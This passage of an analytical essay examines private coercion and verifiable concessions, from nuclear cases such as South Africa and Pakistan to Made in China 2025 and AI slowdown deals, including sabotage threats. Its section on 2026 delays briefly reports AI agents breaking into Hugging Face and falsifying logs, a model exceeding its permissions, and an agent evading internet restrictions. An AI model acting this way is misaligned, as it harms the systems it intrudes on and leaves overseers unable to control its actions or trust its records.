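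Prime Minister John Vorster cancelled the test, which was to have been "cold", without a core of weapons-grade uranium. South Africa then said that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives and that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and it pledged not to test any. Carter announced these assurances on 23 August. The statement about the site was false, but Carter had been ready to accept a false account of the past. The more important statement, about South Africa's intentions, was also false.

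In April 1978 South Africa's defence minister, P. W. Botha, approved plans to produce nuclear weapons. The country finished its first device by the end of 1979 and eventually had six bombs. The CIA had judged the 1977 demand a success and apparently never learned about the building where South Africa kept the weapons.

Pauly again blames a lack of coercive assurance. Other governments were pressing South Africa both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. South Africa's leaders concluded that complying with the treaty would not end sanctions. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In November 1977, less than three months after Carter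 announced the pledges, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo.

South Africa also had security reasons for wanting a bomb. Cuban troops had arrived in Angola, American support there had ended, and the government had no powerful ally. It might have gone ahead even with a believable promise of relief. Carter's approach let South Africa save face, which made it easier for the government to give its promise, but it also made cheating easy. He asked it not to conduct a test, which satellites could check, and did not insist on seeing the plant where it was enriching uranium.

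### Complying without confessing

Pauly, in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, sees an advantage in this kind of ambiguity. Nuclear technology, like much AI technology, is often dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. Most experts regret this because a government can work towards a bomb while claiming to want electricity. But a government that has been caught can use the same excuse to back down. It can drop the suspicious work, say that the whole programme was always peaceful, and avoid the audience cost of admitting that it broke the rules and then obeyed a foreign power. Pauly therefore suggests that the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, may sometimes achieve more by leaving a false account of the past unchallenged, though he accepts that poor knowledge of past work can hamper later inspections.

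South Africa later used this kind of deniability while giving up its bombs. President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to dismantle the arsenal and join the NPT, but his officials did not want to admit that the weapons had existed. They feared being treated like Iraq, whose nuclear equipment UN inspectors were destroying after the 1991 Gulf War. They could not conceal everything, because even a three-year clean-up would leave traces of uranium enriched to 95 percent, so they planned to admit enriching the uranium but deny making weapons from it.

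The IAEA was surprisingly cooperative. From late 1991 its inspectors checked how much uranium South Africa had produced and whether any was missing, but did not ask why a country without nuclear weapons had hundreds of kilograms of bomb material. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, recalled, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." In March 1993 De Klerk told parliament about the six bombs. The inspectors then visited the weapons factory and compared records of the uranium entering and leaving it. The agency did not confirm until 2010 that no significant quantity was missing.

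This supports Pauly's claim that a government can disarm before it admits to having a weapons programme, but it does not show that deniability persuaded De Klerk to disarm. Pauly attributes that decision mainly to the coming end of white rule and to leaders' unwillingness to let a Black-majority government inherit the bombs. The case also depended on inspectors being able to count a nuclear programme's uranium without knowing what its owners had once done with it.

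Qaddafi's government could not plausibly deny that it had wanted a bomb. Libya had acquired a warhead design, which has no use in generating electricity, and the Americans had a recording of Khan discussing the purchases. The government therefore denied only that anyone had forced it to stop.

### Promises from Taiwan and Pakistan

Washington had far more power over Taiwan than over Libya or South Africa, because Taiwan depended on it for arms, trade, investment and reactor fuel. The declassified records in the appendix to *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* show that American intelligence concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was trying to develop nuclear weapons. An American team later inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites and found strong but circumstantial evidence that it had diverted used reactor fuel and secretly reprocessed it. IAEA inspectors had examined the sites intensively the previous July and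 missed this.

In September 1976 Taiwan's government promised the United States that it would give up reprocessing, and further American pressure in 1977 stopped the work. The demand was not wholly private, because the *Washington Post* reported on the programme and officials used leaks to add pressure. But the United States avoided denouncing a friendly government, and Taiwan gave way without a public confrontation.

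The concession did not last, and in the 1980s Taiwan resumed work that could have led to a bomb. The United States found out largely because Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. After he left for the United States in January 1988, the Americans made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Taiwan's dependence on Washington explains why it yielded both times, which fits Miller's finding that such dependence discourages nuclear programmes. But its promise in the 1970s had not removed the fear of China that made it want a bomb.

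In 1975 the United States used a similar mixture of private threats and authorised leaks against South Korea. American officials threatened to withhold its annual $225 million in military aid and loans for its nuclear industry. Carnegie and Carson report that South Korea suspended talks on buying a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and its formal weapons programme that December. South Korea had another reason to comply, since the United States protected it from North Korea and might have reconsidered that protection.

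Pakistan also made promises, but under very different conditions, because the United States needed its help to supply the Afghan resistance after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent an envoy, Vernon Walters, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, with American intelligence about the nuclear programme. As in Libya two decades later, the Americans shared their evidence in private. Zia denied that Pakistan was building a bomb and privately assured the United States that it would not, but the work continued.

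Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in a memorandum that year, quoted in the appendix, that none of the available options was likely to end the weapons programme completely. American intelligence concluded in 1986 that Pakistan could produce a weapon. The Reagan administration still kept certifying to Congress that Pakistan did not have one, because admitting the truth would have forced it to cut off aid.

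In this case secrecy helped Washington avoid carrying out its own threat. Congress had made the punishment automatic, and the president's officials avoided triggering it. Zia could see how much they needed him, so he had little reason to believe the threat. Showing him the evidence did not help, because he was more worried about India's nuclear capability than about exposure. Pakistan did not openly test a nuclear weapon until May 1998, and American officials had pressed it not to. But India's tests earlier that month probably did more to end Pakistan's restraint than any change in American pressure.

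| Case | How secret the demand was | What the target conceded | How the coercer checked | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2003 | Secret talks, after years of public sanctions | Its whole nuclear weapons programme | Expert visits, IAEA inspections and removal of equipment | Yes, but the coercers helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011 |
| South Africa, 1977 | Private threats and photographs, after a public Soviet accusation | One test, and a pledge not to build a bomb | Satellites, with no access to the enrichment plant | No open test followed, but it built six bombs |
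| Brazil, 1975 | Secret until the press found out | An order for reprocessing plants | The deal collapsed first | No |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Private threats and authorised leaks | A reprocessing purchase and its formal weapons programme | American surveillance | It built no bomb |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Private pressure and some leaks | Reprocessing | American inspections and a CIA informant | No, it had to stop again in 1988 |
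| Pakistan, 1980s | Private warnings and evidence | Assurances that it would not build a bomb | American intelligence, without agreed inspections | No |

Libya's concession lasted best, and it did so after the programme was no longer secret. By September 2004 Libya had let the Americans ship out everything it had bought from Khan, so restarting would have meant buying the equipment again. South Africa and Pakistan only stated their intentions and kept their enrichment plants. How well a promise lasted seems to have depended more on what the coercer could inspect or remove than on how it had made the demand, though six cases with such different stakes cannot establish this firmly.

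### When Washington kept violations quiet

Governments may also hide a nuclear violation for reasons unrelated to sparing the violator. Carnegie and Carson argue that exposure can encourage other states to cheat, either because violations start to seem common and their consequences milder or because a neighbour wants its own bomb in response.

Suppose American intelligence discovers that a country is secretly building a nuclear bomb, and believes a rival would build one too if it found out. If public exposure would make the first country stop, exposure leaves no violators. If the first country would continue anyway, exposure leaves two violators and silence leaves one. A government that wants to limit the number of nuclear states should therefore publicise violations it can reverse, and hide those it cannot reverse and that others are likely to copy.

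Carnegie and Carson checked this against 13 nuclear programmes, using declassified records to establish what American officials expected at the time. They found that Washington hid five of them: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case officials doubted that the government would comply and worried that other states would follow its example.

Israel is their clearest example. By 1969 American officials believed that it had a nuclear weapon and that giving it up would be too risky for any Israeli prime minister. That September President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor declare that it had one. Kissinger had written that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The *New York Times* reported the arsenal the following year, but it remained an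 open secret. American officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to keep Arab governments from seeking their own bombs or Soviet nuclear protection, and to keep countries such as West Germany and Japan from following Israel's example.

Washington treated India similarly. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, the State Department told its embassy to respond in a "low-key" tone, although American intelligence expected India to build weapons covertly. The dual-use excuse suited both governments, because other countries could keep pretending that nobody had broken the rule.

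Carnegie and Carson's explanation is convincing for Israel and India, where the records show officials discussing imitation directly. They acknowledge that it is weaker for Pakistan, where the wish to keep aid flowing would be enough to explain the silence. They also define publicity so broadly that it includes telling other governments in private. They therefore classify Libya, Taiwan and South Korea as publicised cases, even though Washington and London hid the Libyan talks from Israel, the IAEA and most of their own officials. Because of this definition, their results do not show that public demands succeed more often than private ones.

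They suggest that the quiet cases include many demands that would have failed in public too, because Washington tended to keep quiet about programmes it already saw no hope of stopping.

Hiding violations has its own dangers. Other states eventually learn that the enforcer sometimes covers for violators, and may begin to suspect programmes that do not exist. The violator gains some leverage, because it can threaten to reveal what the enforcer wants to keep quiet. South Africa built its nuclear strategy around this leverage. If its enemies seemed about to overwhelm it, it planned to display or test a bomb to draw the United States in on its side. P. W. Botha said, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running."

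## Who would see a national AI programme back down

Most of the governments in these nuclear cases hid their programmes or denied having them. China and the United States advertise their work on AI, and in September 2026 both publicly rejected calls to slow it down. Either country's leader would therefore have something to lose by being seen to yield, though they would face different critics and have different excuses.

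### China as the target

President Xi Jinping has personally promoted China's progress in AI. In April 2025 he chaired the first study session on AI since 2018 for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he urged them to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master advanced chips and basic software without relying on foreigners. That December he praised Chinese AI models and chips in a New Year's address to the whole country, as Fortune's *Xi touts China’s AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year’s speech* (2025) reported. He mentioned them in the same passage as a space probe and a new aircraft carrier, according to the text on the Shenzhen Foreign Affairs Office's website.

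In March 2026 China's government promised in its new five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The state planning body claimed that China already led the world in AI research and use, according to CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*.

Much of this prestige comes from using AI widely. The plan covers AI agents that need little human guidance and robots for industries that are short of workers. In November officials said they would extend the "AI Plus" initiative across more industries by 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

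The humiliation of backing down would therefore depend on the demand. If Washington asked China to abandon one very large training run, the computing work that produces a new model, Xi could comply and still point to factories full of Chinese AI. He would have much more trouble explaining why China had stopped developing new models or making its own chips.

Xi could also justify a pause with his own past statements. At the Politburo session he spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In January 2026 he warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). Officials who wanted to hide a foreign threat could say they had closed a project because it was unsafe or wasteful.

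The safety excuse became harder to use in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, claimed Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. The claim had some basis, since Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. Chinese readers have now heard that slowing down is an American scheme, so a later slowdown could look like surrender even if the American demand stayed secret.

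The public would still be the easiest to keep uninformed, because the party controls the news. The other Politburo members have studied AI with Xi and would probably expect an explanation. Military officers would learn of a demand that affected their systems. Company executives and provincial officials might hear only that a project had ended, but they would have lost money and influence and would want to know why.

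Foreigners might notice a retreat too. Tilly Zhang, an analyst quoted by CNA, believes China has made a flagship strategy of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. If Chinese companies stopped releasing such models, users around the world would see the change within months, though they might not guess the reason.

### Made in China 2025

Beijing has already retreated from one prestigious technology programme, or at least from its name, under American pressure. In May 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a plan to catch up with foreign rivals in robotics, aerospace, clean-energy cars and other industries. One target was for Chinese suppliers to hold 70 percent of the market for certain basic components and materials by 2025. Chen, in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, counted more than 1,400 articles mentioning the plan in Xinhua and *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, between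 2015 and 2017. Five American news outlets published only 17 between 2014 and 2017.

In March 2018, the US trade representative mentioned the plan 116 times in a report on unfair Chinese practices. The administration then announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, some of them linked to the plan. In May its negotiators went to Beijing and demanded that China stop subsidising the plan's industries, according to an Australian report that fijivillage republished. The talks ended without a deal. On 17 May the plan's name almost disappeared from Xinhua and *People's Daily*.

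Chinese officials also began to play the plan down, telling foreigners that its most unpopular parts were only proposals by academics, according to a Reuters report that Free Malaysia Today published as *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (2018). *Global Times* wrote that China had become "overconfident" about its technology, which offered a respectable reason for modesty. The central government later stopped requiring local governments to work on the plan, and officials largely removed phrases such as "self sufficiency rate" from policy papers, according to *Evolving Made in China 2025* by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China.

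The policy largely continued. A local official told the *Wall Street Journal* that he could no longer mention the plan "because the Americans don't like it" but that support for important industries would continue, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *Beijing Drops Contentious ‘Made in China 2025’ Slogan, but Policy Remains*. According to South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China’*, the change in local governments' instructions affected the plan "in name only". The name began to reappear in the state press in May 2019, after another round of trade talks collapsed.

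Chen calls the silence a "concession in perception". That describes it better than "quiet concession", which requires some compliance. The United States had demanded an end to subsidies, and dropping the slogan does not seem to have been one of its main demands. Chinese officials had also made such excuses before the tariffs. In 2016, they dismissed a technical road map for the plan as "just a think tank exercise", according to WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*.

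Still, the new wording may have been worth something to both sides, since a coercer that badly wants to announce a victory may settle for a change of words. The plan's name disappeared in the same week that President Donald Trump offered relief to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had lost access to American parts. Dropping the name may have been part of an exchange, though Chen accepts that the timing could be a coincidence. Trump later presented its disappearance as proof that China had abandoned the plan, according to PBS's *Made in China 2025*. His commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, was more careful. The Daily Star's *Beijing eases back on 'Made in China 2025' amid trade talks* quoted him as saying that playing the plan down "doesn't mean they've dropped it".

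The most useful lesson for an AI programme is that Beijing easily dropped a name it had promoted for three years. Party control of the media evidently makes it easy to retreat in words. How hard it would be to retreat in substance is still unknown, because the industries kept their support and few people at home had reason to object. The American demand was also public, so the case provides no direct evidence about private ones.

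Even this limited retreat did not stay secret. Three state-media journalists told Reuters about the order to avoid the name, and an official directive repeating it leaked in June. Anyone with access to the newspapers' archives could also count the missing articles, as Chen did. Foreign analysts would also notice if a celebrated AI project vanished from the state press.

### The United States as the target

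American leaders also describe AI as a contest with a winner. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy called "Winning the Race". That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, in an order that compared it with the Manhattan Project. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's appeal, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and that only China was happy about it. He also called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

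In answering critics at home, Trump has already come close to vowing never to slow down, so making a demand privately would not free him from that position. If he slowed American AI after a secret Chinese threat, he would have to explain why he had changed his mind about the hoax, and opponents could quote his claim that a slowdown would please China. A president who had said none of this would have more room to back down, though Trump left himself a little by also saying that "we can put guardrails" on AI.

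Most Americans think AI is moving too fast anyway. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. Sixty-four percent of adults, and 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly, while only 8 percent of adults said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

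Opinion shifts when pollsters raise the possibility of losing the lead. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In another September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the country had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

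None of these polls measured national pride in AI or how voters would judge a president who slowed AI development because of a foreign threat. Nobody seems to have published a survey on either question in China. The nearest evidence is Quek and Johnston's experiment about a dispute with Japan, in which Chinese respondents accepted a concession more readily if it did not follow American threats. If Americans felt the same way about AI, a president might gain support by slowing development for safety but lose support by slowing it because Beijing had made threats. But the experiment may be a poor guide to how voters would react if they were afraid of AI itself.

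In Congress, the angriest reaction to a known concession would probably come from Trump's own party. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned in September that hasty regulation would make the country "lose the race to China". Democrats would find it harder to attack a slowdown that most of their voters want, though they could attack a secret deal with Beijing. Barack Obama urged them to campaign on AI, including a plan for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

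Some company leaders would welcome a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. He accused them of acting partly from fear of lawsuits if someone used their products in a damaging cyberattack. His criticism would also make a good cover story. A company could stop a project, cite safety or legal risk, and let the president say he had nothing to do with it.

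Investors care less about national honour, but they look closely for signs of a slowdown. Shares in the chip and memory makers Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7 percent after the September appeals, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. If a real pause led a company to cancel chip orders, its suppliers' shareholders would want to know why. Their questions would make it harder to stop work unnoticed, though they would not reveal a Chinese threat.

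### Laboratory, company or secret project

A government that runs its own AI laboratory can close it with an order. Few people outside the government need to hear about the foreign demand, although Congress may question an American laboratory that depends on public money. But if leaders have celebrated the laboratory as a national achievement, they will have nobody else to blame for closing it.

A private company with state backing can spare the state some embarrassment by presenting the decision to back down as its own. This would be more convincing in the United States, where several AI executives have already asked for a slowdown, than in China, where executives generally have not. But the chief executive has to satisfy a board, lawyers and staff, any of whom may learn the real reason. A demand covering the whole industry would have to reach several companies, which increases the risk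 of a leak. Trump claims to have "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but if he used it against one that refused, the dispute could end up in court.

The public takes no pride in a programme it has never heard of, so keeping the demand private prevents less humiliation. The people who would resent losing the programme are mostly the officials, officers and scientists who work on it, and many of them would learn that it had stopped anyway.

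We can roughly compare the three with the earlier algebra, by weighing the humiliation that secrecy prevents, (1 − q)h, against the pressure the coercer loses through secrecy. Suppose the threatened punishment would do the target 100 units of harm, and the threat seems 10 percentage points less likely to be real when the coercer makes it in private. The lost pressure is then 10 units. These numbers and the others in the comparison are invented.

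| Programme | Humiliation from yielding publicly (h) | Chance of a leak (q) | Humiliation prevented | Does privacy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrated state laboratory | 30 | 20% | 24 | Yes |
| State-backed company | 20 | 60% | 8 | No |
| Secret programme | 5 | 10% | 4.5 | No |

For the company, privacy would help if the chance of a leak fell below 50 percent. That might be realistic if the president had to persuade only one chief executive, but much less so with five.

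The figure for the secret programme depends on the public staying indifferent even after an ultimatum reveals that the programme exists. But citizens would learn about the programme and the foreign threat on the same day, and they might decide that the country had to defend the programme. If that raised the humiliation cost above about 11, a private demand would again be the better choice.

A Chinese effort to build superintelligence, if there is one, would probably belong in this last group, because Beijing does not boast about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. A televised American ultimatum about a hidden project could help spread that idea and make it hard for Xi to give up a programme that had carried little public prestige.

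## What an AI programme could concede quietly, and how the other side would know

A government that gave in to a secret demand over AI would have to order somebody to stop doing something. Voters and reporters might never hear of the order, but the coercer has to find out whether anyone obeyed it. If it can't, it may punish a government that complied.

### Five possible concessions

Delaying a training run would probably be the easiest concession to make quietly. A large run keeps tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and the public rarely knows when one is due to start. The engineers and the managers who reserved the computing power know, but runs often start late because of faulty hardware or disappointing tests. A rival's satellites can find a large data centre and measure the heat it gives off, but they can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or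 answering customers' questions with an old one. The rival would need a spy or a way into the company's network to find out. Training software regularly saves its progress, so engineers could resume an interrupted run within days.

A limit on automated AI research would be even harder to see. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research and development "intelligence recursion", as opposed to the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They think it is the most plausible way for one country to pull far ahead, so a worried rival might well ask for this limit. Few people outside the research staff would notice it, and managers could explain it by saying that the AI agents had been breaking security rules. To check, a rival would have to read the laboratory's internal records. Even then, the two governments could disagree about how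 much human involvement makes research "assisted". A manager could also undo the limit in minutes by changing the agents' permissions.

Anyone can check whether a company has withheld a model, since a rival's officials can try to buy access. Customers, investors and journalists would also notice if they were expecting the release, though the company could say that the model needed more safety testing. But withholding a model proves little, because the company and its government can go on using it themselves, and a rival that fears new cyberweapons cares more about that than about sales. The company could also release the model at a day's notice.

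A government could instead have a company move computing power from training to other work, such as running existing models for hospitals and factories. The research team would lose chips and complain, while customers might notice only faster service. Commercial demand would be a good excuse, and in China the order would fit Xi's plan to spread AI across industry. The data centre would look much the same from outside and use about as much power as before. The company could return the chips to training within days, unless it had removed the fast network connections that let thousands of them train one model together.

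Admitting inspectors would give a rival the best evidence of compliance, but it would be the hardest concession to hide. Guards, technicians and the security services would know that foreigners had entered the building, and legislators might hear of it. The host could describe the visit as a technical exchange on safety. It could also expel the inspectors within a day, but the rival would notice at once and would keep whatever they had learned.

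### Proof that stays private

The concessions that are easiest to hide from the public are mostly the hardest for a coercer to verify. In the transmitter example, the neighbour's engineers could tell from their own side of the border whether the jamming had stopped. A slowdown in AI research produces no such signal. Uranium leaves traces, and inspectors in South Africa could count it without asking what it had been for. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to translate documents.

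Suppose the coercer thinks the target is as likely to cheat as to comply, and its spies would catch one cheater in five. If they find nothing, the chance that the target is complying rises only from 50 to 56 percent. If inspectors who would catch nine cheaters in ten find nothing, it rises to 91 percent. A coercer that wants to be 80 percent sure before it calls off a cyberattack would go ahead if it had only its spies to rely on, even if the target had fully complied.

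The target may therefore want verification as much as the coercer does, because without it the coercer's assurance that it won't attack a target that complies is worth little. Suppose a leader would lose 25 from public humiliation and 100 from an attack. Without inspectors, the chance of a leak is 10 percent, and the chance that the coercer attacks after the target complies is 30 percent, so the leader expects to lose 32.5 on top of the concession itself. If inspectors raised the chance of a leak to 40 percent but cut the chance of an attack to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall to 15. The leader should let them in unless they would also learn secrets worth more than the 17.5 saved.

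Spying is the most private form of verification, because the target does not have to let anyone in. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", which would let a well-resourced government read much of what happens inside them. But a coercer that relies on a stolen password cannot easily tell the target what it has seen, and it loses access when the company fixes the weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. A company that has just had a security breach will want that level of protection, and a government that has secretly promised to slow down cannot tell the company why it should hold back.

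*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI systems as inspectors. They would examine a site's code and activity and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits, so that no foreign expert would see the designs. This could keep the proof among a handful of officials. However, each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and a clean report from one data centre would not rule out violations at another that the coercer has never found.

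### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

American companies have recently made safety a familiar reason for delay. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

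In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again.

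Nobody has produced evidence that foreign pressure caused any of these delays. But the delays suggest a government could blame a forced delay on safety concerns without arousing much suspicion. News reports disagreed about the cause of the late September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing if a foreign threat had also been a cause.

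But the companies could point to real incidents. The victims of the July attack knew about it independently, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did. A company that stopped work because of a secret threat might have no incident to cite, and its safety staff would know that. It would do better to wait for a genuine problem and then react more strongly than it otherwise would, but that could take longer than the coercer would allow.

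The known delays also became public quickly, mostly because the companies announced them. Companies may have delayed other work without telling anyone, so the known cases cannot show how well delays can be kept secret. Chinese laboratories do not have the same record of public safety pauses, so a safety excuse might attract more attention there.

A believable cover story also makes a concession harder for the coercer to verify. If Washington had secretly agreed in August to slow down, Beijing would have read the same announcement as everyone else and could not have told a concession from a precaution. A pause of two weeks might satisfy the company's safety staff without giving the rival anything it wanted.

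### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the best-known proposal for threatening another country's AI programme. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta. They argue that any great power would refuse to let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and would threaten to sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

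The threatened measures form an escalation ladder, from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to use these measures, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also see the threat as leverage for demanding inspections.

Governments can establish common knowledge between themselves without a public ultimatum. A state could publish a general policy on which kinds of AI project it would disrupt, then privately tell a particular government that its project was about to become one of them. Like the American law on nuclear sanctions, the policy would not single out any country. The public policy would make the private message more believable, and the target could stop without appearing to obey. If both the policy and the demand stayed secret,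 the target's generals might misread the first cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible, but compellence needs an explicit demand. They suggest that early sabotage can serve as a message when other communication has failed. The target could easily mistake that sabotage for a software fault.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from critics at RAND, an American research institute. A government loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or a rival destroys it, so even a believable threat might not make it stop. This objection fits the earlier formula for a threatened strike that would destroy the programme. Suppose the project is worth 10, the humiliation of yielding in public is a loss of 10 for the leader, and sabotage would destroy the project and do 5 of further harm. The target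 then loses 20 by conceding in public and at most 15 by refusing, so it refuses even if it is certain that the sabotage will come.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat need not cover the whole project. A state can tie it to an especially dangerous method, such as intelligence recursion, and leave the target free to continue with safer ones. If giving up that method would cost the target d, it concedes to a private demand when

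p ≥ (d + qh) / (v + c),

where q is again the chance of a leak. For a public demand, q is 1. If the method is worth 3 of the project's 10, the target has to believe the following before it gives in.

| What the coercer demands | Public threat | Private threat that cannot leak |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole project | Never enough | 67 percent chance of sabotage |
| Give up one dangerous method | 87 percent | 20 percent |

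On these invented numbers, privacy matters more when the threat is sabotage than when it is heavy punishment, because sabotage adds little pressure to outweigh the humiliation of backing down. The target would most readily accept a small demand delivered privately, such as a limit on research methods. But such limits are also the hardest to verify, so the target could most easily cheat on them.

The table also assumes that sabotage would destroy the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, argues that deterrence might slow the most advanced systems for a while but would be unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. If sabotage delays the target by only a few months, the threat is weaker than these figures suggest. The paper also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat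 left. That would make the punishment harsher and the danger of war much greater.

Timing is also in dispute. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Quiet diplomacy depends on the longer estimate even more than sabotage does. Kissinger and Dobrynin took eight months to settle what counted as a submarine base, even though both sides could see the ships they were arguing about.

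Other critics say that a state with poor intelligence about its rival might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from the race for superintelligence and exists with or without MAIM. They recommend starting with somewhat ambiguous limits and clarifying them in continuing talks between governments. A private channel suits these talks because officials can discuss a particular company or data centre without naming it publicly.

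They also reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. Even if they are right, the target's public may not agree. A country that believes it is building medicines and better software will see the threat as an attack on its progress, as the argument for secrecy predicts.

### The promise on commercial spying in 2015

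The United States has used the threat of punishment once before to get a promise from China about computer activity that is hard to observe. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions against foreign hackers and those who profited from their work. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing such sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's top security official, to Washington for urgent talks.

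On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for disagreements over it. China had always denied stealing trade secrets, so Xi could promise not to do it without admitting that China ever had. Both countries made the same commitment, so he could also make the promise as an equal at the White House. The threat of sanctions had appeared in a newspaper, but the two sides settled the terms in private and Obama never had to impose them.

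Whether China kept the promise is still in dispute. Within a month, the American security company CrowdStrike said it had detected hackers linked to China trying to break into seven companies, the first on the day after the announcement. Another security company, FireEye, reported in 2016 that successful Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to Chinese military reforms and public exposure of the hackers as well as American pressure. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

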